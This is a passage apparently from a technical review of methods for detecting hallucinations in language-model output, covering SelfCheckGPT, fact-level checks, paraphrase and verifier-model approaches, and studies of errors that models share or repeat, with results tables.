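Manakul and colleagues found no standard dataset for testing such methods, so they made one. They took WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, and randomly picked 238 subjects from the 20% with the longest opening paragraphs. GPT-3 (text-davinci-003, now several generations old) wrote a Wikipedia-style passage about each subject at temperature 0, then 20 samples at temperature 1.

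Human annotators then labelled all 1,908 sentences of the main passages. They rated 516 (27.0%) accurate, 631 (33.1%) partly inaccurate and 761 (39.9%) entirely made up. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences. They agreed fairly well on whether a sentence was accurate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but less well when they also had to separate partly inaccurate sentences from entirely made-up ones, where kappa was 0.60.

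The first three columns of results below are AUC-PR scores. The last is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between passages' average scores and their average human labels. ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) made the judgements for the prompting method.

| Method | Finding any inaccuracy | Harder subset | Finding accurate sentences | Passage-level correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 | – |
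| GPT-3's probability for the least likely token | 87.51 | 35.88 | 50.46 | 57.83 |
| BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 44.23 | 58.18 |
| Question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 48.14 | 61.07 |
| N-gram (rarest word) | 85.63 | 41.04 | 58.47 | 64.71 |
| NLI | 92.50 | 45.17 | 66.08 | 74.14 |
| Prompting | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 | 78.32 |

Because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate, guessing would score about 73. Prompting's 93.42 is therefore only about three quarters of the way from guessing to a perfect score of 100.

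The harder subset leaves out 32 passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely, and counts only major inaccuracies as errors. Just under 30% of the remaining 1,632 sentences had one. Prompting scored 53.19 on this subset and guessing scored 29.72, so prompting got only a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. This figure is more useful to someone trying to find the invented sentences in a passage that is partly accurate. The 32 invented passages probably also raised the passage-level correlations, because they are easy to rank last.

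NLI and prompting beat every score computed from GPT-3's token probabilities on all four measures. The three simpler methods were all worse at finding inaccurate sentences than one of those scores, the probability of the least likely token. Because some companies withhold token probabilities, Manakul and colleagues also tried using probabilities from another model, LLaMA-30B. Its average token probability had a passage-level correlation of only 21.72, presumably because LLaMA's probabilities partly reflect how much GPT-3's style differs from its own.

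### Checking against a reference text

In the same experiment, Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article, using the same comparison methods. Comparing the two results shows how much less accurate the check is when the user has no reference source.

| Prompting, comparing each sentence with | Finding any inaccuracy | Harder subset | Finding accurate sentences | Passage-level correlation |
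|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 samples | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 | 78.32 |
| The Wikipedia paragraph | 93.59 | 65.26 | 73.11 | 85.90 |

The reference text hardly changed the headline score in the first column, but it added 12 points on the harder subset, about 1.5 times what the samples had added over guessing. It also took one judgement per sentence instead of 20.

NLI gained less from the paragraph. Its score on the harder subset rose from 45.17 to 48.14, and its passage-level correlation from 74.14 to 78.84. The n-gram method's correlation fell from 64.71 to 28.67, because one paragraph has too few words to fit even a simple statistical model. Results for BERTScore and question answering were mixed. A reference text therefore helps most when the comparison method is good at detecting whether the text supports a claim. It also helps only where a suitable text exists, and Wikipedia biographies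 are unusually favourable in that respect.

### What the judgements cost

The average passage had about eight sentences, and the prompting method compares each one with 20 samples, so a passage needs about 160 judgements in addition to the 20 generations that produce the samples. Manakul and colleagues estimated that the roughly 38,000 judgements for the whole dataset cost $200 with GPT-3 or $20 with ChatGPT at 2023 prices, which is about 84 or 8 cents per passage. The number of judgements grows with both the length of the passage and the number of samples.

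Prompting worked almost as well with four samples as with 20. Using four reduces the work to about 32 judgements per passage, and the passage-level correlation fell only from 78.32 to 76.47, still above the 74.14 that NLI reached with all 20 samples. But an NLI model is small and needs little compute, and Manakul and colleagues suggest that it may be the most practical choice.

The choice of judging model mattered about as much as the number of samples. When GPT-3 judged its own text using four samples, the correlation was 73.11, three points lower than with ChatGPT as the judge. The two models gave opposite answers in 1,405 of 7,632 judgements, or 18%. Weaker models of the time, including LLaMA, couldn't do the task at all. Newer judges have not improved much on ChatGPT at this task. When Sawczyn and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.1 70B, it scored 93.60 at finding inaccurate sentences,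 compared with 93.42 in the original test.

### From sentences to facts

SelfCheckGPT gave all four sentences of the Hasagić biography a score of 0.9 or 1.0, so its scores did not show which facts were right. FactSelfCheck, the method of Sawczyn and colleagues, scores each fact instead. A language model first lists the people, places and other things in the passage, then the relations between them, and finally breaks each sentence into triples such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure).

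One version of the method extracts triples from the samples as well and counts exact matches. For a fact *f* and *N* samples,

score(*f*) = 1 − (number of samples whose triples include *f*)/*N*

A second version replaces exact matching with a language model that judges whether each sample's triples support the fact. In a third, FactSelfCheck-Text, the model judges whether each sample's text supports the fact, without using triples from the samples. This is SelfCheckGPT's prompting method applied to facts rather than sentences, except that it discards unclear judgements instead of counting them as 0.5.

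In the Hasagić biography, three correct facts scored 0.00 (his nationality), 0.05 (his playing for the national team) and 0.20 (his profession). Three false ones scored 1.00 (his birth date), 0.85 (his debut year) and 0.55 (his position). A cut-off of 0.3 separates the correct facts from the false ones in this group of six. However, it also wrongly flags a triple stating that he made appearances for the club Željezničar, which scored 0.60 although he did play there, according to his Wikipedia biography.

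Such false alarms were common. Sawczyn and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, compare 5,488 facts from the 238 passages with the subjects' Wikipedia biographies, and took its verdicts as the correct labels. FactSelfCheck-Text scored 93.41 at finding the false ones. SelfCheckGPT scored 86.18 when each fact inherited the average score of the sentences containing it, and random scores gave 65.79. The raw counts, at the best cut-off for each method, are more informative:

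| Method | False facts flagged (of 3,705) | True facts flagged (of 1,783) |
|---|---|---|
| FactSelfCheck-Text | 3,530 (95%) | 832 (47%) |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 3,503 (95%) | 1,213 (68%) |

Both methods catch nearly all the false facts. Checking facts instead of sentences mainly reduces the number of true facts that are wrongly flagged, but almost half still are. One likely reason is that a true detail that few samples mention looks the same as an invented one. The labels may also contribute, since a true fact that the Wikipedia biography omits would count as false. Because Sawczyn and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same data, both methods would probably do somewhat worse on new passages.

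Only 175 of the false facts, about 5%, passed by scoring below 0.3. A score that low requires support from more than 70% of the samples, so GPT-3 rarely repeated a false fact that consistently. GPT-3 was well suited to this kind of check because it made many errors that varied from sample to sample.

The extra detail takes more computation. With about 23 facts per passage and 20 samples, FactSelfCheck-Text needs around 470 calls to a language model, roughly three times as many as SelfCheckGPT. Counting exact matches needs only about 30 calls, because the model processes each sample once and a simple program does the counting.

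Sawczyn and colleagues built a second dataset, FavaMultiSamples, with 460 answers to more varied requests. Only 21.7% of its 5,660 sentences contain an error, which makes it a better model of ordinary use. To compare methods at the sentence level, they gave each sentence the worst score among its facts.

| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 21.70 | 78.30 |
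| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 32.58 | 85.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 46.91 | 88.39 |
| FactSelfCheck-Text | 42.80 | 86.15 |
| FactSelfCheck, exact matches | 48.52 | 80.21 |

NLI, which had nearly matched prompting on the biographies, did much worse than prompting here. Exact matching was the best method at finding inaccurate sentences, but was hardly better than guessing at finding accurate ones. It may have come first partly because of how AUC-PR treats ties. Exact matches are rare, so many sentences probably share the worst possible score, and Sawczyn and colleagues warn that a detector which gives everything the same score can get a high AUC-PR. They make this point to explain a different result on the same dataset, where methods appeared to get worse at finding errors as the number of samples grew. On the biographies, performance improved quickly up to five samples and then levelled off.

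### Correcting the flagged facts

Sawczyn and colleagues tested whether flagging errors helps a model correct them. They told GPT-4o to correct the GPT-3 biographies from its own knowledge, with no further help, with a list of the sentences that SelfCheckGPT had flagged, or with a list of the facts that FactSelfCheck had flagged. GPT-4o then compared the corrected sentences with Wikipedia.

| Help given to the correcting model | Factual | Non-factual | Refused to correct |
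|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 74% | 4% |
| List of flagged sentences | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| List of flagged facts | 31% | 64% | 5% |

Sawczyn and colleagues report that flagging facts increased factual content by 35.5%, compared with 10.6% for flagging sentences. In absolute terms, the gain from flagging facts was eight percentage points, and nearly two thirds of the sentences were still wrong. Human annotators had rated 27% of the original sentences accurate, so correction without flags may have achieved nothing, although human labels and GPT-4o's verdicts are not strictly comparable. A consistency check can locate a doubtful birth date, but a correcting model that doesn't know the real one can only guess again or refuse.

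Deleting doubtful claims avoids this problem. Bouchard and colleagues tested this on biographies written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which about 72% of the claims were correct. Removing the half of the claims with the lowest consistency scores raised this to about 90%. It also makes the text much shorter and may remove true and useful details. Bouchard and colleagues warn that readers may trust the shortened version too much because it doesn't show where the model was uncertain. Their software therefore keeps the original answer and every claim's score alongside the shortened version.

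### Claims from newer models

Bouchard and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison of these methods on newer models. They used two Gemini 2.5 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The models wrote 500 biographies and 400 answers about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, with ten samples for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash then split the answers into claims and compared each claim with the relevant Wikipedia article.

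In the biographies, between 65% and 79% of the claims were correct, depending on the model, but only 35% to 53% of the sentences were, because one wrong claim makes the whole sentence incorrect. Each sentence contains about five claims, so a check that flags whole sentences also rejects many correct claims.

The simplest claim-level method averages, over the samples, the probability that the sample entails the claim. For a claim *c* and *m* samples *y*₁, …, *yₘ*,

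confidence(*c*) = (1/*m*) Σ *P*(*yⱼ* entails *c*), summed over the *m* samples

Graph-based scoring, a more elaborate method, collects the claims from all the samples, links each claim to every answer that entails it, and gives more confidence to claims that are central to this network. A third method turns each claim into a question and compares the model's repeated answers, much as in the biography test of semantic entropy. The table shows the best AUROC for each method and the number of extra generations (further calls to a language model) it needs for an answer with 25 claims in five sentences.

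| Method | AUROC on biographies | AUROC on science and geography | Extra generations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment of claims | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 | 250 |
| Graph of claims | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 | about 750 |
| Questions about claims | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 | 125 |
| Entailment of sentences | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 | 10 | 50 |

Simple entailment was within 0.01 of the best method in every combination of model and dataset, so the extra work of using the graph brought almost no improvement. Using more than five samples also made little difference.

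Entailment worked better than SelfCheckGPT's rule of ignoring the neutral verdict, and better than counting only contradictions, for all five models and both datasets. In the earlier example, where a sample said almost nothing about a claim, entailment and SelfCheckGPT's rule gave nearly the same result. But if the 8% and 2% are swapped, SelfCheckGPT's rule treats the sample as 80% supportive, while entailment treats it as only 8% supportive. A sample's silence about a claim therefore seems to help detect these models' errors, even though it also causes false alarms about true details.

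Asking questions about claims did badly because many small claims don't correspond to any good question. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". If the question is what her profession was, "comedian" is also correct, so the samples can disagree without any of them being wrong. Asking whether she was an actor gives the answer away. Farquhar and colleagues had used larger units containing several claims each, which may explain why questions worked better for them.

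Checking consistency also worked better than asking the models directly how confident they were in each claim, though asking directly worked better than the questions. But an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80 is only moderate, and most of the scores are at best moderately calibrated, so they are more useful for deciding which claims to check first than for deciding which to believe.

### A comparison of six methods on small models

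Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, compared consistency with a wider range of alternatives and reached a different ranking. His consistency check draws *K* = 5 answers to a question, extracts the set of claims *C* from each, and measures how far every pair of sets overlaps:

overlap(*j*, *k*) = |*Cⱼ* ∩ *Cₖ*| / |*Cⱼ* ∪ *Cₖ*|

The hallucination score is 1 minus the average overlap over all ten pairs. If one answer makes claims A, B and C and another makes A, B and D, they share two of four distinct claims, so their overlap is 0.5. The overlap is also 0.5 if one answer makes five claims and another repeats all five and adds five more, although the two answers don't disagree about anything. The measure therefore penalises differences in length. It also can't show which claim is wrong, because it gives one score to the whole set of answers.

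Cherif tested four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, on 150 questions from three datasets. Pooled over all 600 answers, the results were:

| Method | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | The model rates its confidence in each claim | 0.688 |
| Self-consistency | Overlap between five answers | 0.638 |
| NLI | An NLI model checks claims against the available context | 0.584 |
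| Semantic entropy | Spread of five answers over meanings | 0.527 |
| Model as judge | A separate model checks the claims | 0.510 |
| Retrieval | An NLI model checks claims against retrieved passages | 0.454 |

This ranking is weak evidence because error rates differed so much between datasets. The models were wrong on 93% of the questions from TruthfulQA (a set built around common misconceptions), 74% of the questions from Google searches, and only 2.5% of the multiple-choice science questions. A detector that used only the dataset a question came from would have scored about 0.91, far above all six methods. Comparisons within a dataset are fairer. Self-evaluation was slightly ahead on TruthfulQA (0.71 against 0.68), and self-consistency was ahead on the search questions (0.64 against 0.56). Self-consistency reached 0.93 on the science questions, but the models made only five errors there.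 When Cherif averaged over combinations of model and dataset instead of pooling the answers, self-consistency came first, but its lead over self-evaluation was not statistically significant.

The bottom half of the table needs even more caution. Cherif reports that semantic entropy, the judge and retrieval gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, so he reversed their scores before computing the results. A user without labelled answers wouldn't know to do this. For retrieval, the reversal made the pooled result worse, lowering it from 0.546 (1 − 0.454) to 0.454. Retrieval gave almost every answer a score near 0.94, which suggests a poor implementation more than a weakness of reference texts, given how much a Wikipedia paragraph helped in 2023.

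Cherif's explanation for the semantic entropy result is that these small models tended to converge on a common misconception when they were wrong, but phrased their answers in more varied ways when they were correct.

### How the choice of test affects the results

All these datasets favour well-documented subjects. Manakul and colleagues chose people with long Wikipedia paragraphs to avoid very obscure ones, and Bouchard and colleagues chose the elements, laws, nerves and mountains with the longest articles. This makes answers easier to label, but it leaves out many of the rare facts on which models guess most. Consistency checks might do better on those facts, because guesses tend to vary from one answer to the next. Scores were lower on science and geography than on biographies, which would fit this explanation, but the tests don't establish the reason.

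How researchers label answers also limits what a score can mean. Li and colleagues included SelfCheckGPT in *OpenHalDet* but gave each answer a single label, because they found it hard to define smaller units consistently across tasks as different as summaries and computer code. A method can therefore score well there by picking out bad answers, even if it can't find the bad sentences in them. Li and colleagues also found that detectors ranked differently depending on the task and the model, so a method that works on biographies may not be the best choice for summaries.

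When an answer includes written-out reasoning, a detector may respond only to the conclusion and not to the steps. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, using answers from five models on four reasoning benchmarks. In one test, they replaced each final answer with the correct one and left the steps untouched. In another, they deleted the lines that announced the final answer. A detector that judged the steps should have performed about as well as before, but the performance of several consistency methods changed a great deal. This suggests that much of their signal had come from agreement between final answers. These methods may still help predict whether a conclusion is right, but a good score from them is not evidence that the steps are sound.

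## Tests that change the question or the model

When asked ten times who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)", Meta's Llama 3 70B named Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea once. The right answer is Rea, who released the song in 1978; Brooks recorded a later cover. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) put the same question ten times to Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model, which named Rea every time.

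A check that only repeats the question would probably pass "Elkie Brooks", because nine of the ten samples agree. All ten came from the same model and the same wording, so whatever favoured Brooks in the first sample also favoured her in the others. Rewording the question can expose an error that depends on the wording, and asking another model can expose one that depends on the first model's training.

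*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) sorts errors by cause, which helps predict which ones each change can detect. Sometimes a model has learned the right fact but answers incorrectly because a word in the question is more strongly tied to a wrong one. Changing keywords works especially well for detecting these errors. Ordinary sampling may be enough to detect an error when the model hasn't learned the fact, and rewording the question will probably not help when the model has learned something false. In the paper's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, no family of detectors was best on every benchmark.

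### Rewording the question

In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) showed how much small changes of wording can matter. They asked for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia pages, using 32 versions of one prompt. The versions combined five changes, such as replacing "date" with "day", moving the date format to the end of the sentence, or leaving the first letter in lower case. They used nine model set-ups at a temperature of 0 or 0.01, so very little of the variation came from random sampling.

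Their consistency score is the chance that two of the 32 answers, picked at random, give the same date. If 24 prompts produce one date and eight produce another, the score is 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. GPT-4, the most consistent model, averaged 70.5%. Scores were higher for famous people. Averaged over all the models, consistency had a correlation of 0.72 with the logarithm of a person's Wikipedia page views.

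GPT-4 gave the right date 54.4% of the time overall, and 90.8% of the time when all 32 answers matched. Perfect agreement was a much less reliable sign of accuracy in Falcon-7B, a weaker model. Its answers all matched for 20 people, but were right for only one of them. Jacomy and Borra did not compare rewording with repeated sampling at a higher temperature, so their experiment doesn't show which finds more errors.

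Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, made that comparison. In their method, a model writes ten paraphrases of the question, and a second prompt filters out any that have changed its meaning. The target model then answers each paraphrase once at temperature 0. A language model compares each new question and answer, taken as a pair, with the original pair. Comparing answers alone would not work, since "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "yes" to "Does 3691 have other factors?" With *k* paraphrases, the score is

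score(paraphrases) = (1/*k*) Σ *Cⱼ*, summed over the *k* paraphrases

where *Cⱼ* is 0 if the pairs are equivalent and 1 if they are not. For the song, one paraphrase might be "Who first recorded 'Fool (If You Think It's Over)'?" Suppose Llama answers four paraphrases with Brooks, Rea, Rea and Brooks. The score for "Elkie Brooks" is then 0.5, compared with 0.1 from the ten repeated samples.

The most striking results, from Zhang and colleagues, also need the most caution. Paraphrasing raised AUROC (out of 100) from 65.9 to 99.4 on 500 questions about whether a number is prime, and from 56.1 to 99.7 on 500 questions about US senators. But the researchers planted the wrong answers in these tests instead of collecting the model's own. The right answer was also "yes" for every number and "no" for every senator, so a program that flagged every "no" as wrong would have scored 100 on the prime questions.

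Two other tests are more realistic, because GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and people labelled them. AUROC rose from 74.2 to 81.3 on 250 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, and from 70.5 to 77.2 on 250 Google queries. Paraphrasing also helped with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, by 5 to 8 points. Most of the benefit came from the first few paraphrases, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using two to four to save money.

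A paraphrase that changes the meaning can make a right answer look inconsistent. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) therefore rejects any paraphrase that adds a condition or changes a name, date, number or relationship. Small changes can still get past a filter. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about which two terms describe the weather. A model reworded the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The meaning is the same, but both human annotators objected that the new version no longer consists of two terms. *SAC3* filters paraphrases with a language model, which may miss the same distinctions as the model that wrote them.

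A correct answer can change even when the question's meaning stays the same. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) asks for the answer again in words that express doubt or certainty. One wrong birth year changed from 1839 to "I am not sure but it could be 1845". But the correct answer to another question changed from Rachel, Nevada, to Las Vegas. A user who counted every change as a sign of error would have rejected the correct answer.

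### Testing the answer itself

Two other methods start from the answer. *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) has a model reconstruct the question from it. The original prompt contains several example questions, each followed by its answer. The program reverses each pair, adds the new answer at the end, and has the model supply the missing question five times at rising temperatures. It then turns the questions into vectors and averages the cosine similarities between the original and each reconstruction. If the average is below 0.91, the program marks the answer as a hallucination.

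This makes sense for a film's cast. A correct list of the actors in *Jumanji* should lead back to *Jumanji*, while an invented list may lead to another film or to none. The test does not suit the song question, because "Elkie Brooks" or "Chris Rea" could answer a question about any of that singer's songs. The right answer would therefore fail along with the wrong one. If each answer is a full sentence that includes the song's title, the model can copy the title into its question, and both answers would pass.

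Yehuda and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 films and 3,000 books, asking for each film's cast and each book's author and year of publication. The answering models were GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama 2, and their error rates ranged from 37% to 87%. The table gives AUROC scores.

| Task and answering model | SelfCheckGPT | Same model reconstructs the question | All three models reconstruct it |
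|---|---|---|---|
| Films, GPT-3 | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.818 |
| Films, Llama 2 7B | 0.820 | 0.823 | 0.874 |
| Films, Llama 2 13B | 0.794 | 0.801 | 0.842 |
| Books, GPT-3 | 0.685 | 0.709 | 0.710 |
| Books, Llama 2 7B | 0.784 | 0.761 | 0.822 |
| Books, Llama 2 13B | 0.751 | 0.771 | 0.807 |

When the same model worked backwards from its answer to the question, the average gain over SelfCheckGPT was only about 0.01. Using all three models raised the gain to about 0.04, but almost all of the increase was on Llama's answers, where the added models included the more accurate GPT-3. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using other models rather than from working backwards.

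Yehuda and colleagues also saw a model invent an answer and then reconstruct the original question from it. The test can miss partly wrong answers too, because a model can still identify the right film from a cast list with one false name.

MetaQA, the method of Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, turns the answer into statements and asks the model whether each is true. It borrows the idea of a metamorphic relation from software testing, where programmers who don't know the right output may still know how it should change when the input changes. If an answer is right, a restatement of it should get a "yes" and a negation should get a "no". Each expected verdict scores 0, each opposite verdict 1, and each "not sure" 0.5. With *N* restatements and *M* negations,

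score = (sum of all the statement scores)/(*N* + *M*)

and a score of at least 0.5 marks a hallucination. This works for the song. Suppose the program writes two restatements of "Elkie Brooks is the original singer", and the model says "yes" to one (0) and "no" to the other (1). It then says "yes" to "Elkie Brooks is not the original singer" (1) and "not sure" to "Someone else recorded the song before Elkie Brooks" (0.5). The score is 2.5/4 = 0.625, so the check flags the answer.

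Asking a model to judge restatements of its answer can expose a mistake it keeps repeating. In one real case, a model kept saying that humans use about 10% of their brains. SelfCheckGPT scored this 0.2, which wrongly suggested the answer was reliable. With MetaQA, the model rejected restatements of the same claim, and the answer scored 0.75, where a higher score means it is more likely to be false. The score would have been higher still, but one supposed negation said that 90% of the brain goes unused, which repeats the original claim. The model correctly rejected that statement, and the formula counted the rejection as evidence that the answer was true.

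Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT on 1,582 questions using F1, a combined measure of precision and recall on which 1 is perfect. Averaged over three datasets, MetaQA scored 0.584 with GPT-4o and 0.427 with Mistral 7B, against 0.403 and 0.229 for SelfCheckGPT. MetaQA still found only half of GPT-4o's errors and a third of Mistral's. The size of its advantage is uncertain because Yang and colleagues give 0.1 as the temperature for all experiments but also say that SelfCheckGPT worked best at 0.5. At 0.1, SelfCheckGPT's samples would have varied very little, which would have put it at a serious disadvantage.

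### Consulting a second model

Xue and colleagues tested whether a better formula could judge answers more accurately from the target model's own samples. Many methods, including semantic entropy and kernel language entropy, can start from the same table of how strongly each of ten answers entails each of the others, but they differ in how they turn it into a score. Xue and colleagues trained a small neural network on tables from answers already labelled right or wrong, to approximate the best possible formula. For three target models on TriviaQA and SQuAD, the best existing method came close to the network's AUROC.

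This is good evidence that new formulas for the same table will bring little improvement, but not proof, because a larger network or more training data might have found a better formula. The best existing method also varied by setting, so a user without labelled examples may not know which to choose. The result doesn't cover information missing from the table, such as answers to reworded questions.

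A second model, the verifier, adds such information. For *m* answers *a* from the target model and *m* answers *b* from the verifier, Xue and colleagues compute two distances, where *E* is the entailment score for a pair of answers:

*d*(self) = 1 − (1/*m*²) Σ *E*(*aⱼ*, *aₖ*), summed over all pairs of target answers

*d*(cross) = 1 − (1/*m*²) Σ *E*(*aⱼ*, *bₖ*), summed over all pairs of one target and one verifier answer

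For the song, the distance within Llama's answers was 0.183, but the distance between Llama's and Mixtral's was 0.922. If a verifier were always right, the distance between its answers and the target model's would equal the target model's chance of being wrong.

Running a large verifier on every question is expensive, so Xue and colleagues consult it only in doubtful cases:

- If *d*(self) is below a lower threshold, the answer passes.
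- If *d*(self) is above an upper threshold, the program flags the answer.
- Otherwise, the program samples the verifier and flags the answer if *d*(cross) reaches a third threshold.

They set the thresholds using 400 labelled answers. The next table shows the results with Llama 3 70B as the verifier, averaged over the target models.

| Dataset | Largest gain in AUROC | Questions sent to the verifier for 70% of that gain | Questions sent for 95% of it |
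|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 78.5% |
| Google queries | 0.07 | 39.5% | 72.0% |

Keeping nearly all the gain therefore saves only 13.5% to 28% of the verifier calls. The rule also normally lets self-consistent errors pass without reaching the verifier, because their distance is near zero. With a lower threshold of 0.2, "Elkie Brooks" would have passed too. Someone mainly worried about repeated errors should instead send some of the most consistent answers to the verifier.

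Other methods use a second model with less computation. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has the verifier compute how improbable the words of a single answer are. A high value indicates a likely error, and neither model has to generate more text. This requires the verifier's token probabilities but not the target's, so the target can be a closed commercial model. Tan and colleagues, whose work on self-consistent errors is covered in the next section, use a second model's hidden states instead.

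### When the verifier is weaker

A weak verifier often disagrees with right answers. In the *SAC3* tests, Zhang and colleagues used Guanaco-33B, an open model, to check GPT-3.5. On the HotpotQA questions, comparing the two models' answers gave an AUROC of 88.0, better than the 81.3 from paraphrasing alone. On the Google queries, the comparison gave 72.7, worse than the 77.2 from paraphrasing. Guanaco also refused many of the senator questions. When every answer in that test was wrong, adding the comparison with Guanaco to the paraphrase score cut the share of wrong answers detected from 97.0% to 85.6%.

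A weak verifier can still help if it has limited influence. When Xue and colleagues used Llama 2 13B to check the much stronger Llama 3 70B, detection improved as they consulted it more often, then got worse. Zhang and colleagues multiply the verifier's scores by a weight, which the user can set below 1 for a less trusted model.

Some of the benefit of using a different model to verify answers may come from that model being more capable. *PROVE* (2026) checks answers to questions about medical images. Its AUROC was 0.726 when each model verified its own answers and 0.821 when GPT-5.4 verified them. But GPT-5.4 reached 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models reached 0.642 to 0.648 on theirs. The verifier's ability therefore probably explains much of the gain, though every model did worst when verifying its own answers.

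As with unanimous samples, the value of a verifier's verdict depends on how often the verifier confirms right answers and how often it repeats wrong ones. The hypothetical figures below assume the target model is right 80% of the time.

| Right answers that the verifier confirms | Wrong answers that it repeats | Chance the target is right if they agree | Chance the target is wrong if they disagree |
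|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 97% | 82% |
| 95% | 50% | 88% | 71% |
| 60% | 10% | 96% | 36% |
| 60% | 50% | 83% | 24% |

When a weak verifier's errors are independent of the target's, its agreement is strong evidence that the answer is correct, but most of its objections are false alarms. If a weak verifier also repeats half of the target's errors, its verdict hardly changes the original 80%. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) argues that agreement between models is weak evidence because they share training data, while disagreement is strong evidence that something needs checking. In the table, this holds for a strong verifier that shares many of the target's errors, but not for a weak one whose errors are independent.

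### How often models make the same mistake

Models make the same errors far more often than by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choice. On the other, which had more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and size. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models across developers and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

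More recent results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so a consistency check could have found some disagreement on nearly every question that the vote got wrong, but also on many that the vote got right.

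Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge other models' work. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. By the formula given earlier for correlated votes, the ten judges were worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

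Part of this overlap comes from the questions, because almost every model is prone to choosing certain wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how likely models were to choose each question's wrong options. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more errors than expected. This correction helps in comparing models, but someone checking an answer needs the uncorrected rate, because a shared mistake is equally hard to detect whether it comes from a misleading question or from the models' training.

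Most of these figures come from multiple-choice tests, which offer few wrong options. Two models guessing an obscure person's birthday have hundreds of wrong dates to pick from, so they should give the same wrong answer less often. On open questions about a popular misconception, they may do so just as often as on multiple-choice tests.

Even when models share errors, a second model can add more than further samples from the first. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared choosing among a model's candidate answers by their agreement with each other and by their agreement with models from other families. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the answering model, agreement across families improved accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on GPQA and 3.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. It improved accuracy by 20 points on a 2024 mathematics competition, but that set has only 30 problems, so the gain was six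 more correct answers.

A verifier from another company can still make the same errors as the model it checks. Tieman and Markou tested whether text compression is a better guide to independence. They measured how much a compression program could shorten two models' answers by processing them together, which reveals shared patterns in the text. Their corrected measure of shared errors is 0 at chance level and 1 at its maximum. It fell from 0.167 for the pairs whose answers were most similar by compression to 0.086 for the least similar. When the pairs were sorted by how much their answers differed in meaning, it barely changed, with 0.141 at one end and 0.139 at the other.

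## Controlled studies of errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked a model which of the widely used structural metals is the lightest. The model answered aluminium in every sample, but the right answer is magnesium, so comparing the samples would not reveal the error. Several research groups have isolated errors of this kind to find out how common they are, what causes them, and whether any detector can catch them.

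### How many errors repeat

Tan and colleagues took each model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They classed a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers entailed one another, and as an inconsistent error if even one sample differed in meaning. They did not count refusals as errors. The number of self-consistent errors fell steeply over the first few samples and levelled off after about ten, so drawing more than 15 would have changed little. Llama 3.1 70B graded the answers against reference answers, and a manual review of 300 grades found one disagreement.

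These are the counts for TriviaQA:

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
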